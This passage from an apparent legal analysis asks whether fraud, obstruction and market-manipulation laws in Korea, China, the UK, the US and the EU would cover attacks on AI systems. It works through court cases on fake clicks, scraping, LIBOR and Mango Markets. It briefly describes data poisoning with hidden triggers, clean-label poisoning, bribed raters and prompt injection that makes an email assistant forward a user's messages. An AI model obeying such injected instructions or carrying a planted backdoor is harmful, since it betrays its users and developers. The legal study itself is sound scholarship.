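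The false information was about who liked the comments, so the comments did not have to be false. In 2023 a Seoul court fined seven of the group's helpers between 1.5 million and 3 million won each. According to The Asia Business Daily's *7 Key Members of Gyeonggomo Involved in 'Druking Manipulation' Fined*, the court found that false information had entered the statistics that rank comments. The helpers had supplied SIM cards in their own and relatives' names so that the group could switch between accounts. Most of them appealed, as did the prosecution. The clicks would have been harder to call improper commands because a macro, as the law firm Shin & Kim points out, automates commands that a system already permits.

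The courts also convicted Kim Kyung-soo, a provincial governor, of conspiring with the group. His two-year sentence became final on 21 July 2021 and removed him from office, as Kim Daehyun reports in *'Druking Comment Manipulation' Kim Kyung-soo Sentenced to 2 Years in Prison*. The main dispute was over what the governor knew. Cho reports in *Partial Guilty Verdict on Comment Manipulation Charges* that the appeal court concluded the governor had watched a demonstration of King Crab at the group's office in November 2016. A briefing document for his visit set out the program's functions and targets, and access logs largely matched the group members' testimony. The Supreme Court of Korea (2021) upheld his conviction because he had shared the group's intention and made an essential contribution to the crime, but it did not discuss what made the likes false.

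Druking's political aim was not an element of the offence, but the appeal court said that trying to steer opinion towards a party during an election made the crime more serious. Park (2019), in *Politics and Internet is an Inevitably Explosive Mix*, argues that prosecuting him violated free speech, since he was commenting and clicking in support of a political position. One reply is that the courts punished him for inventing supporters and not for the opinion, but that distinction is harder to maintain when a court gives a heavier sentence because of the political aim.

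A case about advertising shows how the victim's defences can affect guilt. In July 2017 the head of a document-appraisal firm searched for terms such as "handwriting appraisal" and clicked on a competitor's Naver advertisement about 380 times. Each click took a fee from the competitor's prepaid account, and the advertisement would disappear when the money ran out. Kim Hyung-min, in *A Man in His 60s Fined 3 Million Won for Clicking Site*, reports that the appeal court convicted him for the clicks Naver had charged as valid but acquitted him for those Naver had classed as invalid. The Supreme Court agreed. Kim gives the charge only as obstruction of business, so the conviction may not have been under Article 314(2), but the outcome fits that provision's requirement of an actual effect. If a developer's filter removed every poisoned document before training, a Korean court might similarly find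 that the documents had no effect on the model.

These cases resemble generative engine optimisation. In 2023 prosecutors indicted 35 people over a scheme to push advertisers' posts up portal search results. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Prosecutors Indict 35 Suspects Without Detention for Manipulating Portal Ad Rankings*, six advertising agencies had earned about 21.2 billion won by running macros that repeatedly searched for chosen keywords. The prosecutors charged the agencies' advertisers and intermediaries as well as the people who built and sold the tools. But the fake searches gave the portals false signals about demand. An agency that only publishes flattering articles for a chatbot to find sends no such signal, so a prosecutor would have to show that the articles themselves were false.

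### A search widened to 1,000 km

In 2016 staff at Yeogi Eottae, a Korean hotel-booking app, collected data from a bigger competitor, Yanolja. They worked out the address of the server behind Yanolja's app and the commands the app sent to it, then wrote a program to send those commands directly. Yanolja's app let users search for accommodation within 7 to 30 km of their location, but the program searched within 1,000 km, which covers the whole country. Prosecutors counted almost 16 million accesses between June and October, and argued that the widened search was an improper command that had impaired Yanolja's processing.

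The trial court convicted the company's founder, Shim Myung-seop, and others of most of the charges, and gave Shim a suspended sentence of one year and two months. But it acquitted them of making the server unavailable to customers. Choi Seok-jin explains in *Supreme Court Confirms Not Guilty Verdict for Former CEO of Yeogi Eottae* that the interruptions occurred on weekends and holidays, when traffic was already high. The defendants also did not know how much traffic the server could handle, so the court could not treat the disruption as intentional.

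The appeal court acquitted the defendants of all charges. Choi Seok-jin reports that the court reasoned that the server existed to return accommodation information in response to commands, and that a wider search was still a use for that purpose. The legal newspaper 한국법률일보 adds that the court found insufficient evidence of impairment or of an intent to obstruct Yanolja's business. The Supreme Court upheld the acquittal in May 2022, setting out its general definitions but not discussing the 1,000 km search specifically. It also rejected the charge of intruding into Yanolja's network, because the company had no technical barrier and its terms of use restricted how people used the data, not who could access it.

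Judge Jang Byeong-jun defends the acquittal in *웹 크롤링을 통한 데이터 수집행위에 대한 형사법적 문제 검토*, a study of the criminal law on automated data collection. Yanolja had put the distance limit in its app but not in its server, so a command that exceeded the app's limit did not conflict with anything the server was set up to do. The prosecution had pointed to peaks of about 90 requests a second. Jang replies that extra traffic is not impairment while the server still performs its function.

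Both King Crab and the Yeogi Eottae program sent huge numbers of automated commands that the operator would have refused if asked. King Crab's commands gave the system false information about the people behind them, while the Yeogi Eottae program sent genuine queries and received accurate answers. Despite the acquittal, Yanolja won damages for unfair competition in the civil courts.

The decision matters to the tester, who sends crafted prompts to a company's live model. If a restriction exists only in the company's app, a Korean court might treat a prompt sent directly to the model as normal use. A safety filter on the server would give the prosecution a stronger case, because it is part of the system that receives the command. Even then, a model that answers a forbidden question may not have been impaired, and a tester who wants to find out whether a filter works does not necessarily foresee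 that the test will obstruct the company's business.

### Cotton in an air sampler

In February and March 2016, environmental officials in the Chinese city of Xi'an lowered their district's pollution readings by stuffing cotton into the air samplers of an automatic monitoring station. A court convicted five people of damaging a computer information system under Article 286 of the Criminal Law, even though this method did not require changing the station's code. The Supreme People's Court later published the decision as Guiding Case 104, which lower courts must take into account in similar cases.

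Article 286 punishes people who violate state regulations by deleting, altering, adding to or interfering with a computer system's functions, if the system then cannot operate normally and the consequences are serious. The maximum sentence is usually five years. The offence requires intent but no further purpose such as fraud.

Caixin's *Court Papers Reveal How Officials Faked Xi'an Air Pollution Readings* (2018) reports that Li Sen, who ran the monitoring unit in Chang'an district, stuffed the samplers 12 times between 5 February and 6 March, and that three subordinates did so another 12 times on his instructions. When the station moved to a new site, Li kept a key and memorised the password to its monitors. The station sent hourly readings to a national centre, which noticed during an audit on 5 March that they were unusually low. InforMEA's *Guiding Case No. 104*, a summary on a United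 Nations portal for environmental law, gives the court's comparison with nearby stations, based on PM10, a measure of fairly coarse airborne particles.

| Period in March 2016 | Tampered station | Nearby stations |
|---|---|---|
| 5 March, 7 p.m. to 10 p.m. | 361 to 213 (down 41%) | 316 to 361 (up 14%) |
| 6 March, 4 p.m. to 5 p.m. | 188 to 426 (up 127%) | 318 to 310 |
| 6 March, 5 p.m. to 7 p.m. | 426 to 309 (down 27%) | 310 to 304 |

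The readings for finer particles were also abnormal, for almost a day in late February and for more than three days in early March.

The court found that the defendants had violated state regulations, because environmental laws forbid officials to falsify monitoring data. An earlier official interpretation of the law on computer crime defined computer systems to include automated equipment, and the court treated the sampler as an integral part of the monitoring system. The decisive step rested on an interpretation by China's highest court and highest prosecuting body, under which interfering with the sampling of an environmental monitoring system counts as damaging a computer information system if it seriously distorts the data. This interpretation took effect in January 2017, after the tampering but before the judgment that June.

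The court also had to find serious consequences. It noted that the defendants had tampered repeatedly and that the false readings had been published online in real time. The environment ministry had then used them to rank the air quality of 74 cities, and the rankings had gone to the State Council, China's cabinet. Li received 22 months in prison, and the three subordinates 15 or 16 months.

The remaining defendant, He Limin, who headed the district's environmental protection bureau, received 19 months. He Limin argued that he had only acquiesced. The court answered that he had known what the others were doing and had asked for a lower pollution index. Caixin reports Li's evidence that He Limin had told staff to do whatever it took to lower the readings, and that Li had sent him a photo of a sampler and explained how to tamper with it.

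In Guiding Case 104, the Chinese court reached nearly the opposite conclusion to the one Siva Kumar and colleagues reached about US law in 2020. In their analysis, an adversarial input that fools a model does not damage it, because the model is still intact. The Xi'an monitor was also intact and measured the air that reached it, but the court treated the distorted input as a malfunction of the system. By that reasoning, someone who alters a stop sign so that a driverless car misreads it has damaged the car's computer.

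The case may not extend that far, because the interpretation is limited to environmental monitoring. A prosecutor in another field would have to find a state regulation that the accused had violated and show serious consequences. A pollution monitor is also an unusually clear example, since its only task is to report a true value, and nearby stations can show roughly what that value should be. A chatbot's restaurant recommendation can't be checked against a true value in this way.

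### "False" and "improper" applied to training data

False information is easy to identify when each piece of data records a simple fact, such as a viewer watching a broadcast. Language models also learn from novels, satire, propaganda and honest mistakes, and developers collect this material knowing that much of it is untrue. A false sentence in the training data therefore does not stop the model from working as intended, whereas a fake click makes a count wrong. A court might reasonably require the prosecution to show that the model had become worse at something the operator relies on it to do.

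The requirement of falsity works best against the promoter. A fake article that praises a product contains objectively untrue statements, and the promoter wants a chatbot to repeat them. The promoter publishes the article without entering it into a computer, but the phrase "other means" in Korean law extends to indirect effects. The corrector, who publishes true pages, is safe. Even one who gets a fact wrong should be safe, because someone who believes a statement does not intend to supply false information.

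A requirement that data be false is harder to apply to poisoning. The gibberish in Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents is neither true nor false, and an attacker who contributes correctly labelled samples makes no false statement in any of them. The German phrase "incomplete data" fits slightly better, since German lawyers consider data incomplete when it omits what someone would need to understand the real situation. A hidden trigger might count as such an omission, but section 263a would still require a financial loss.

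A prosecutor could also argue that a sample is false because of what it implies. The man who clicked on his competitor's advertisement 380 times did click, and only the implied interest in the service was false. Similarly, someone who adds a sample to a public data set implies that it is an ordinary example, when its real function is to install a backdoor. The argument is plausible, but a court that accepted it would find it hard to acquit the illustrator, who also posts pictures that are not what they seem.

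A Korean prosecutor could avoid the problem by relying on "other means", which do not have to be false. The case would then depend on whether the model was impaired. With 250 documents, the model produces nonsense whenever the trigger appears, so it no longer works as intended. With 100, it works normally, and the poisoner would escape punishment because Korea does not punish attempts. A court might reach a different result under the rule on fake clicks if it decided that a document impairs a model as soon as it enters the training data. But that rule concerned statistics meant to count real clicks, and applying it to a model that shows no ill effects would be a large step.

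Prompt injection is the best match for "improper command". An email assistant exists to help its user, and a hidden instruction to forward the user's messages to a stranger plainly differs from that purpose. Jang's older, narrower definition requires wrongly changing, deleting or adding to a program's instructions. Hidden text could meet that definition too if a court accepted that ordinary language can be part of a program, which fairly describes the system prompts that companies write for their models. Someone who hides a trigger in training data gives no command when the model is trained on it. The command comes later, perhaps from another person, when the trigger appears in a prompt.

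Korean courts do not convict a person of obstructing business by deceiving someone, under Article 314(1), when the deception succeeded only because the victim's staff failed to make proper checks. The standard example is a bank clerk who opens an account based only on an applicant's unsupported answers. This rule does not apply directly to Article 314(2), which covers entering false information into a computer. If courts extended it, a person who poisoned web pages might escape conviction because the developer had trained a model on them without filtering them.

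## Whether an input must be false, and whether a machine can be deceived

Fraud is broader than the false-data offences of Korea, Japan and Germany because it applies whether the lie is told through a computer, by post or in conversation. But a prosecutor must identify something false or misleading, and many manipulated inputs are neither.

The US wire fraud statute, 18 U.S.C. § 1343, punishes anyone who uses interstate or foreign electronic communications to carry out a scheme to defraud, or to obtain money or property by false pretences, representations or promises. The maximum sentence is usually 20 years. The falsehood must be material, meaning it could influence the recipient's decision, and the accused must intend to defraud. Under section 2 of the UK's Fraud Act 2006, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation to make a gain or cause a loss. As with wire fraud,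 the lie does not have to succeed. A representation is false if it is untrue or misleading and the person making it knows that it is, or might be.

### Fake reviews, true samples and real trades

A fake review fits these definitions well. A reviewer who praises a kettle after "a year of daily use" but never owned one has made a false statement of fact to get people to spend money. The promoter's fake articles also fit if they make factual claims. Courts generally treat vague praise, such as calling a kettle the best in the world, as sales talk that no reasonable buyer relies on. When a chatbot repeats the false claim to a shopper, the lie still passes from one person to another, so a court need not decide whether the chatbot itself was deceived.

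The promoter would not have a complete answer to a wire fraud charge just because the kettle works and is worth its price. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the US Supreme Court held that someone who uses a material lie to bring about a transaction can commit wire fraud without trying to cause the other party an overall financial loss.

Clean-label poisoning is much harder to prosecute as fraud, because every label is correct. A prosecutor in the UK or Korea might argue that a poisoned sample falsely passes for an ordinary one, and UK law would help because it covers implied and misleading representations. The argument is more convincing if the data set's rules address hidden triggers. Both offences also concern money or property, and an attacker who wants a model to fail at a chosen moment may not be trying to gain any or to make anyone else lose any.

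Falsity is hardest to find in a real trade made to move a price. The buyer pays real money to a willing seller, and the resulting higher price is the actual market price. Laws against market manipulation cover such trades based on their purpose or effect, but a fraud prosecutor must still identify a falsehood.

### The Mango Markets loan

That difficulty was central to *United States v. Eisenberg*. Mango Markets was a cryptocurrency trading and lending service that ran automatically on a blockchain, with no staff to approve loans. In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg put about $5 million into each of two Mango accounts. One account then sold the other about 480 million perpetuals, which are contracts whose value follows the price of an asset. These followed the price of Mango's own token, MNGO, and were worth about $18 million at just under 4 cents each.

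Eisenberg then bought large amounts of MNGO on other exchanges. Mango's software took its prices from those exchanges, and within an hour it recorded a roughly thirteenfold rise in the token's price. The buying account now showed a paper profit of about $220 million, which the software counted as collateral, and Eisenberg borrowed about $110 million in other cryptocurrencies against it. The selling account had lost as much as the buying account had gained but had only $5 million to pay with. When the price of MNGO fell back, the collateral became nearly worthless, and the users whose deposits Eisenberg had borrowed bore the loss. He later returned about $67 million under a deal with holders of the token.

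In April 2024 a jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. In Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Fraud Conviction Undercuts Exchange Code Defense* (2024), the lawyer Jonathan Schmalfeld doubted the wire fraud conviction, saying "He didn't even lie to the machine."

Judge Arun Subramanian agreed in May 2025 and acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud, finding too little evidence that he had made any false representation. Prosecutors had argued that he implied he would repay by using the platform's "borrow" function. According to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*, the judge found no evidence that Mango required users to promise repayment, or that "borrow" carried any obligation there. Mango had no terms of service, and the button could as easily have been labelled "access collateral". Prosecutors also argued that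 Eisenberg had falsely represented his collateral as valuable, but the judge found that the platform had measured its actual value automatically, so he had not misstated it. Mango's software, like the pollution monitor in Xi'an, accurately measured something that someone had tampered with.

The judge vacated the other two convictions, for commodities offences, because prosecutors had not tied those offences closely enough to the Southern District of New York. A federal defendant is entitled to a trial in a district where the crime took place, and Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico. The ruling did not clear him of manipulation, and under *Smith v. United States* (2023) improper venue does not bar a retrial in a proper district.

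The government has appealed against the wire fraud acquittal. Because a jury had already convicted, a successful appeal would restore the verdict without a new trial. According to DL News, prosecutors argued in a brief of 22 December 2025 that the ordinary meaning of "borrow" includes an intention to repay. They also pointed to Mango's user guide, under which borrowers had to pay interest and keep a "Health Ratio" above zero until they repaid the loan. And they argued that fraud does not require a written contract, since courts regularly uphold convictions for informal false promises. No ruling on the appeal appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

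The user guide is probably the strongest of these points, because it challenges the judge's view of the evidence as well as his reading of an English word. Eisenberg could answer that the health ratio only describes when the software will sell a borrower's collateral, and that this description is not a promise by the software's user. Another New York judge has acquitted two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, of wire fraud over $25 million in cryptocurrency because they had not lied, as 凤凰网 reported in *麻省理工兄弟12秒取走2500万美元加密货币被判无罪，法官称欺诈指控须以撒谎为前提* (2026).

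A government victory based on the word "borrow" would do little to bring data poisoning within the law of fraud, because someone who publishes a web page presses no button that could imply a promise to a developer. The operator of a public data set, though, could ask contributors to confirm that their samples contain no hidden triggers. An attacker who confirmed this would be lying, even if every label was correct. But private companies' forms would then help decide what is criminal, a result that worried the majority in *Van Buren* when it considered terms of service. The risk is smaller in fraud, because the prosecution must also prove a material lie and an intent to defraud.

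### True answers given for a bad reason

Interest-rate benchmarks resemble training data more than Mango's price feed does, because they combine numbers that many people submit. LIBOR, which lenders once used worldwide to set interest on loans and derivatives, averaged a panel of banks' daily answers to a hypothetical question: at what rate could you borrow from other banks just before 11 a.m.? For the dollar rate, the administrators usually took 16 answers, dropped the four highest and four lowest, and averaged the other eight. If one of those eight banks raised its answer by 0.08 percentage points and stayed in the middle group, LIBOR rose by 0.01 points. On contracts covering $10 billion for three months, that was worth about $250,000.

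Traders at several banks asked the colleagues who submitted these rates to raise or lower them to suit the traders' positions. In *United States v. Connolly* (2022), the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit reversed the wire fraud and conspiracy convictions of two former Deutsche Bank traders, Matthew Connolly and Gavin Black, and ordered their acquittal.

Prosecutors argued that the bank had one true rate, which it would have submitted had the traders not intervened, and that any other answer was false. The court looked instead at what the banks had been asked, which was the rate at which a bank *could* borrow. If Deutsche Bank could have asked for, been offered and accepted a loan at the submitted rate, the answer was true whatever the reason for choosing it. The government had not proved that the bank could not have borrowed at those rates. The judges accepted that the traders' conduct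 might have been unfair, but held that without proof of a false or misleading statement it was not wire fraud.

English courts had taken a harsher view. A jury convicted Tom Hayes in 2015 of eight counts of conspiracy to defraud over LIBOR, and another convicted Carlo Palombo in 2019 of one count over EURIBOR, a similar rate for the euro (Haslam, 2025, *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)*). *Connolly* helped to reopen both cases. The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, referred them to the Court of Appeal in 2023. According to Jenner & Block's *UK Supreme Court Decision in R v Hayes/Palombo*, the Commission saw a real possibility that the court would prefer the American judges' account of how LIBOR worked. The court did not, and it dismissed both appeals.

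The UK Supreme Court unanimously quashed the convictions on 23 July 2025, on narrower grounds than those in *Connolly*. The trial judges had told the juries, as a matter of law, that a rate was not a genuine or honest answer if the person submitting it had taken "any account of the commercial interests" in choosing it (quoted from the judgment in 5SAH, *Supreme Court Judgment & Central Legal Errors*, 2025). Whether an answer was genuine was a question of fact for the juries to decide. An analysis on Mondaq explains the court's view that there was rarely a single correct rate. A submitter could honestly choose from a range, particularly on days when the bank had no actual borrowing to compare with, and wanting to help a trader did not in itself make the choice false or dishonest.

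The American court found that the prosecution had failed to prove falsity, while the UK Supreme Court found that the jury had not been properly asked to decide the question. The Supreme Court said there was ample evidence on which a properly directed jury could have convicted Hayes, and it did not hold that the submissions were true or that the defendants' conduct was lawful. The Serious Fraud Office, which had prosecuted both men, decided not to seek a retrial. In its *Response to Supreme Court judgment* (2025), the office added that the same misdirection might make five other traders' convictions unsafe, but that it considered a sixth man's conviction safe because he had pleaded guilty.

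AI developers also rely on people's answers to questions that have a range of honest answers. For example, they pay people to rate a chatbot's replies and train the next version on the ratings. Suppose a company bribes a rater to favour replies that mention its products, and the rater does so only when two replies are about equally good. Each rating is defensible, but together they bias the model towards the company's products. Under the reasoning in *Connolly*, a prosecutor would struggle to call any one rating false if the question was simply which reply is better. The bribe might be a crime, and the rater might have broken an express promise to be impartial. A UK jury could also decide that a rating chosen for money was not a genuine opinion, but a judge could not tell the jury to assume so.

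### Representations made to machines

Before the Fraud Act, a person who typed false details into an automated system, with no human involved, might have deceived nobody under English law. Judges had understood deceiving someone as getting them to believe something false, and a machine has no beliefs. Section 2(5) of the Act removed this problem. A person can make a representation by submitting it, or anything that implies it, in any form to a system or device designed to receive, convey or respond to communications, "with or without human intervention".

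A chatbot plainly responds to communications, so a user who gives one a false name to get a refund can commit fraud even if no employee sees the conversation. A driverless car's camera fits that description less well, because its designers built it to observe the road, though a prosecutor might argue that a road sign is a communication and that the car responds to it. Similarly, someone who writes a web page may not have "submitted" anything when a developer's software collects the page for training.

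The more serious limit is that section 2(5) covers only who or what may receive a representation, which must still be untrue or misleading. If Eisenberg had been tried in England, Mango's software would have counted as a recipient, and a representation about what someone intends to do is enough under the Act. But the court would still have had to decide whether "borrow" implied a promise to repay. An American court might not need a special provision for machines. Judge Subramanian acquitted Eisenberg because he found no falsehood, and a clear lie to the same software would have been a different case.

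After the LIBOR scandal, Parliament also created an offence specific to benchmarks, in section 91 of the Financial Services Act 2012. It came too late to apply to Hayes and Palombo. The table compares its two branches with the general fraud offences.

| Offence | What must be false or misleading | Who or what receives it | State of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| US wire fraud | A material statement, pretence or promise | The statute does not specify | Intent to defraud |
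| UK Fraud Act 2006, section 2 | An express or implied representation | A person, or a system or device | Dishonesty, knowledge that it is or might be untrue or misleading, and an aim of gain or loss |
| UK Financial Services Act 2012, section 91(1) | A statement made in the course of setting a benchmark | Another person | Intention that the recipient use it to set the benchmark, and knowledge or recklessness as to its being false or misleading |
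| UK Financial Services Act 2012, section 91(2) | An impression, created by conduct, of a price, value or interest rate | The statute does not specify | Intention to create the impression, and knowledge or recklessness both as to its being false or misleading and as to its possible effect on a benchmark |

Section 91 makes the mental element easier to prove, because the prosecution need not show dishonesty or an aim to make money. Someone who carelessly submits a wrong number still commits no offence, since recklessness requires awareness of the risk. The section applies only to benchmarks that the Treasury has specified, which gives people some warning that they are held to a higher standard. But the statement must still be false or misleading, which the prosecution failed to prove in *Connolly*. A bank that submits a defensible rate for a selfish reason could still argue that its statement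 was neither.

The second branch is a more interesting model for AI inputs, because conduct alone can create an impression. A similar offence could cover a person who alters a stop sign so that cars classify it as a speed limit sign, and a court would not have to decide whether the sign "represents" something to a camera. The offence would still be hard to apply to clean-label poisoning, because a prosecutor would have to identify the false impression that accurate samples create, and would probably end up describing the attacker's hidden purpose instead.

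### "Code is law"

Eisenberg's defence drew on the idea, popular among cryptocurrency developers, that "code is law". Axios' *Crypto trader disputes talk of manipulation in Mango Markets case* (2024), published as the trial opened, summarised this as the view that anything a blockchain marketplace's software allows is permitted.

A serious argument supports it. People who deposit money with an automated lender have agreed to let a program decide what happens to it, and the program is often available for anyone to read beforehand. If the developers publish no other rules, a court that convicts a user for breaking an unwritten one is inventing the rule after the event. The developers can also fix a flaw more easily than a court can define it. Similar reasoning has succeeded elsewhere. The American court in *Kane* let off a gambler who had found a winning sequence of buttons on a poker machine,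 and the Korean courts acquitted Yeogi Eottae's staff after considering the purpose of Yanolja's server.

Prosecutors in *Eisenberg* replied that Mango's algorithm was ordinary software, much like the programs banks use to approve loans. People controlled it and could pause or change it, as they did in response to Eisenberg's trades. On this view, a borrower who lies to a bank's loan program commits fraud even though a program approves the loan, and the same rule applies on a blockchain. The comparison is sound if Eisenberg lied, but the judge could not find a lie.

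The acquittal is also narrower than the slogan. Bathgate, Stansfield and Sohail (2025), in *Mango Markets Guilty Conviction Overturned on Appeal*, caution that the court did not hold that everything code permits is lawful. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) explains that what a platform's software allows can affect whether conduct there is deceptive, because it shapes what users expect of each other. But the judge did not treat Mango's code as relevant to the purchases Eisenberg made on other exchanges, which he assessed by their effect on the wider market. Law360's *Cyber Consultant Convicted Of $53M Uranium Finance Heist* also reports that a Manhattan jury took about two hours to convict a consultant of fraud and money laundering over money taken from another automated cryptocurrency exchange.

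Taken literally, "code is law" would also legalise nearly all hacking, since every successful attack makes a computer do something its code allows. To avoid that result, defenders of the principle must distinguish what the code permits from what it merely fails to prevent. They can do so only by looking outside the code, to documents, customs or the evident purpose of the system, which is the same kind of evidence prosecutors used when they cited Mango's user guide.

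The idea is weaker still for machine-learning models. A lending program contains explicit rules that a careful user can read, such as how much collateral a loan requires. A language model has billions of parameters, and its developers cannot list how it will respond to every input. When an email assistant follows an instruction hidden in a message, no one wrote a rule permitting strangers to command it, so the fact that it followed the instruction is poor evidence that anyone agreed to let them.

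## Market manipulation: purpose, recklessness and effect

Laws against market manipulation can cover real trades like Eisenberg's even when nobody has lied. Some define the offence by the effect on a price and others by what the trader intended, so the same trades can be lawful under one definition and criminal under another.

| Rule | Effect required | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| US price manipulation | An artificial price, except for an attempt | Specific intent to cause an artificial price |
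| US Rule 180.1 | None | Intention or recklessness; wilfulness for a crime |
| US spoofing ban | None | Intent to cancel an order before anyone accepts it |
| EU Market Abuse Regulation, Article 12(1)(a) | A misleading signal or an abnormal price, actual or likely | None stated, but the trader can prove legitimate reasons |
| EU criminal directive | A misleading signal or an abnormal price | Intention |

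### The four-part price test

The main US statute is the Commodity Exchange Act. It covers derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, such as wheat or an interest rate. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) enforces it through civil cases, and the Justice Department prosecutes crimes under it. The Act forbids manipulating a price but does not define manipulation, so the courts developed a test with four parts:

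1. The defendant had the ability to influence market prices.
2. An artificial price existed.
3. The defendant caused it.
4. The defendant specifically intended to cause it.

A price is artificial if it does not reflect legitimate forces of supply and demand. Beville and Rahill (2025), in *3 Rulings Show Hurdles To Proving Market Manipulation Fraud*, identify this requirement as a major reason manipulation is so hard to prove, since the effect may be brief or mixed with the effects of other trading. A charge of attempt does not require proof of the second and third parts, but the CFTC must still prove intent to cause an artificial price, not just intent to move the price.

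That distinction helped to decide *CFTC v. Wilson* (2018), the agency's first manipulation trial since 2008, according to Ropes & Gray's *Screaming into a Pit* (2018). Donald Wilson's trading firm, DRW, held interest-rate contracts with a face value of $325 million. Each day, a settlement price determined how much money passed between DRW and the firms on the other side of the contracts. As Sullivan & Cromwell's *CFTC v. Wilson* (2018) explains, the exchange calculated this price by averaging the bids and offers on its electronic platform during a 15-minute window. If there were no bids or offers, it used the rates for similar contracts traded elsewhere.

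From January to August 2011, DRW posted bids in that window well above those rates. Nobody else posted anything, so its bids raised the settlement price and the other firms had to pay it more. The CFTC accused DRW of "yelling into an empty pit" and put its profit at $20 million or more.

DRW's bids had moved the price, and the firm had wanted them to. The remaining questions were whether the new price was artificial and whether DRW had intended it to be. Judge Richard Sullivan, sitting without a jury, ruled for DRW on both. He found that the firm sincerely believed the contract was worth more than its bids and would have traded with anyone who accepted them. The CFTC had argued that any price influenced by DRW's self-serving bids was illegitimate. The judge replied that this would merge the second part of the test into the fourth, and would stop anyone who already held a contract from bidding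 for more.

A&O Shearman's *CFTC Declines To Appeal Ruling That It Failed To* reports that the CFTC did not appeal. Goelman stresses in *Decision in DRW Makes It Even Harder For The CFTC To Prove* that the agency lost even though Wilson had admitted trying to move the price and had succeeded.

DRW resembles the corrector, who publishes true pages so that a chatbot will stop repeating an error. Both tried to change an output, stood to gain from the change and believed that the new output was more accurate. Under an offence modelled on the four-part test, that belief would protect the corrector. But the prosecution would usually have to prove that an answer was artificial, and many chatbot answers have no true value to compare them with.

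### Three bans with three mental elements

Judge Sullivan applied the law as it stood before the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. That Act added three bans on disruptive trading to the Commodity Exchange Act, in section 4c(a)(5), and they require different levels of fault.

The first forbids trading that "violates bids or offers", which means paying more than the lowest price on offer or selling for less than the highest bid. It mentions no state of mind. Kluchenek (2013), in *Deterring Disruption*, reads it as imposing strict liability, and so does the CFTC, although the agency has said it does not intend to pursue someone for a single accidental trade. The second forbids intentional or reckless disregard for orderly trading during the closing period, so carelessness alone does not violate it.

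The third ban covers spoofing, which the statute defines as placing a bid or offer while intending to cancel it "before execution", meaning before anyone accepts it. For example, a trader who wants to buy cheaply might place large orders to sell. Other traders see what looks like heavy supply and lower their prices. The trader then buys at the lower price and cancels the sell orders. The sell orders were real, because anyone could have accepted them before they were cancelled, but the trader never wanted to fill them.

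The definition of spoofing does not mention an artificial price or an intent to mislead. Commenters asked the CFTC to read manipulative intent into the three bans, and it refused because the statute contained no such words. But its guidance is strict about the intent to cancel. Cadwalader's *CME and ICE Disruptive Trading Practices Rules Summary Chart* (2015) notes that reckless or negligent trading cannot be spoofing, but that a single order can be, even if part of it is filled before the trader cancels the rest.

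In July 2013 the CFTC brought its first case under the ban, against Panther Energy Trading and its owner, Michael Coscia. Mondaq's *CFTC Update Commodity Futures Trading Commission Assesses Penalty in First Spoofing Case* predicted more cases, because the agency now had a much lower burden of proof. Under the ban Congress had passed, the CFTC had to prove what the trader planned to do with an order rather than what the price should have been.

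### Recklessness under Rule 180.1

Dodd-Frank also required the CFTC to write a broader rule against manipulation, which the agency modelled on Rule 10b-5, the main US rule against securities fraud. Rule 180.1 bars anyone from "intentionally or recklessly" using a manipulative scheme to defraud or making misleading statements in connection with derivatives or commodities. The CFTC's *Prohibition on the Employment, or Attempted Employment, of Manipulative and Deceptive Devices* (2011) explains that a person can break the rule without creating an artificial price or intending to create one. The companion Rule 180.2 kept the four-part test for price manipulation without fraud. A civil penalty for manipulation can reach $1 million per violation, or three times the gain if that is more.

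The agency usually defines recklessness as conduct so far below ordinary care that it is hard to believe the person did not know what they were doing. This standard suits false statements well, because someone who reports a price to an index without checking it, while aware that it is probably wrong, misleads people just as a liar does. The rule separately exempts a person who mistakenly sends inaccurate information to a price-reporting service in good faith. An AI offence could include a similar exemption for someone who tries to make a correction but gets a fact wrong.

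Recklessness fits genuine trades much less well. If a purchase is unlawful only because the buyer wanted to mislead others about demand, it is unclear what recklessness would mean. Every large buyer knows that buying may raise the price, and a rule that treated this awareness as fault would cover much ordinary trading. The law firm Clifford Chance has argued against applying recklessness to trades on the open market, where the older law required specific intent. In explaining the rule, the CFTC quoted a Supreme Court decision describing manipulation as "intentional or willful conduct", which supports part of this argument. CME Group, which runs futures exchanges, complained more generally that the rule was too vague for traders to know what it forbade.

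The difficulty is smaller in criminal cases, because the Act makes a breach of the rule a felony only if it is wilful. Recklessness therefore matters mainly in civil cases about what people say.

The same division would suit AI inputs. A person who publishes a fake safety warning, knowing that chatbots may repeat it, could reasonably face liability for recklessness. If recklessness were also enough for true material, anyone who knows that their pages influence chatbots could face liability, and that now includes most businesses with a website.

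### The European definitions

Article 12(1)(a) of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which has applied since 2016, defines manipulation by its actual or likely effect. A transaction, order or other behaviour is manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, or if it secures, or is likely to secure, a price at an abnormal or artificial level. The regulator does not have to prove what the trader intended.

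Purpose matters again in the defence, because a trader can avoid liability by establishing legitimate reasons for the behaviour and showing that it conformed to an "accepted market practice". The second condition makes the defence narrow, because a national regulator must have formally accepted the practice, and regulators have accepted few. Most concern contracts under which a broker keeps up trading in a company's shares. An honest trader whose orders seem to send a misleading signal may therefore have to persuade the regulator that the signal was not misleading.

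Other parts of Article 12 apply a negligence standard. Someone who spreads false or misleading information about a financial instrument, or supplies it for a benchmark, is liable if they knew or ought to have known that it was so. The EU thus judges trades by their effects and statements by what the speaker should have realised.

These rules lead mainly to fines and trading bans. Directive 2014/57/EU requires member states to impose criminal penalties for manipulation, at least when it is serious and intentional. It also drops the word "likely", so the misleading signal or abnormal price must actually occur, although states must punish attempts too. They may also punish recklessness or serious negligence. Denmark does not take part in the directive.

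DRW might have fared worse under the European regulation. A regulator could have argued that DRW secured the settlement price at an abnormal level by posting bids far above comparable rates, and only in the window that set that price. DRW could have disputed that the level was abnormal. But its sincere belief in the contract's value, which helped it win in New York, would have been a defence only if it was also following an accepted market practice.

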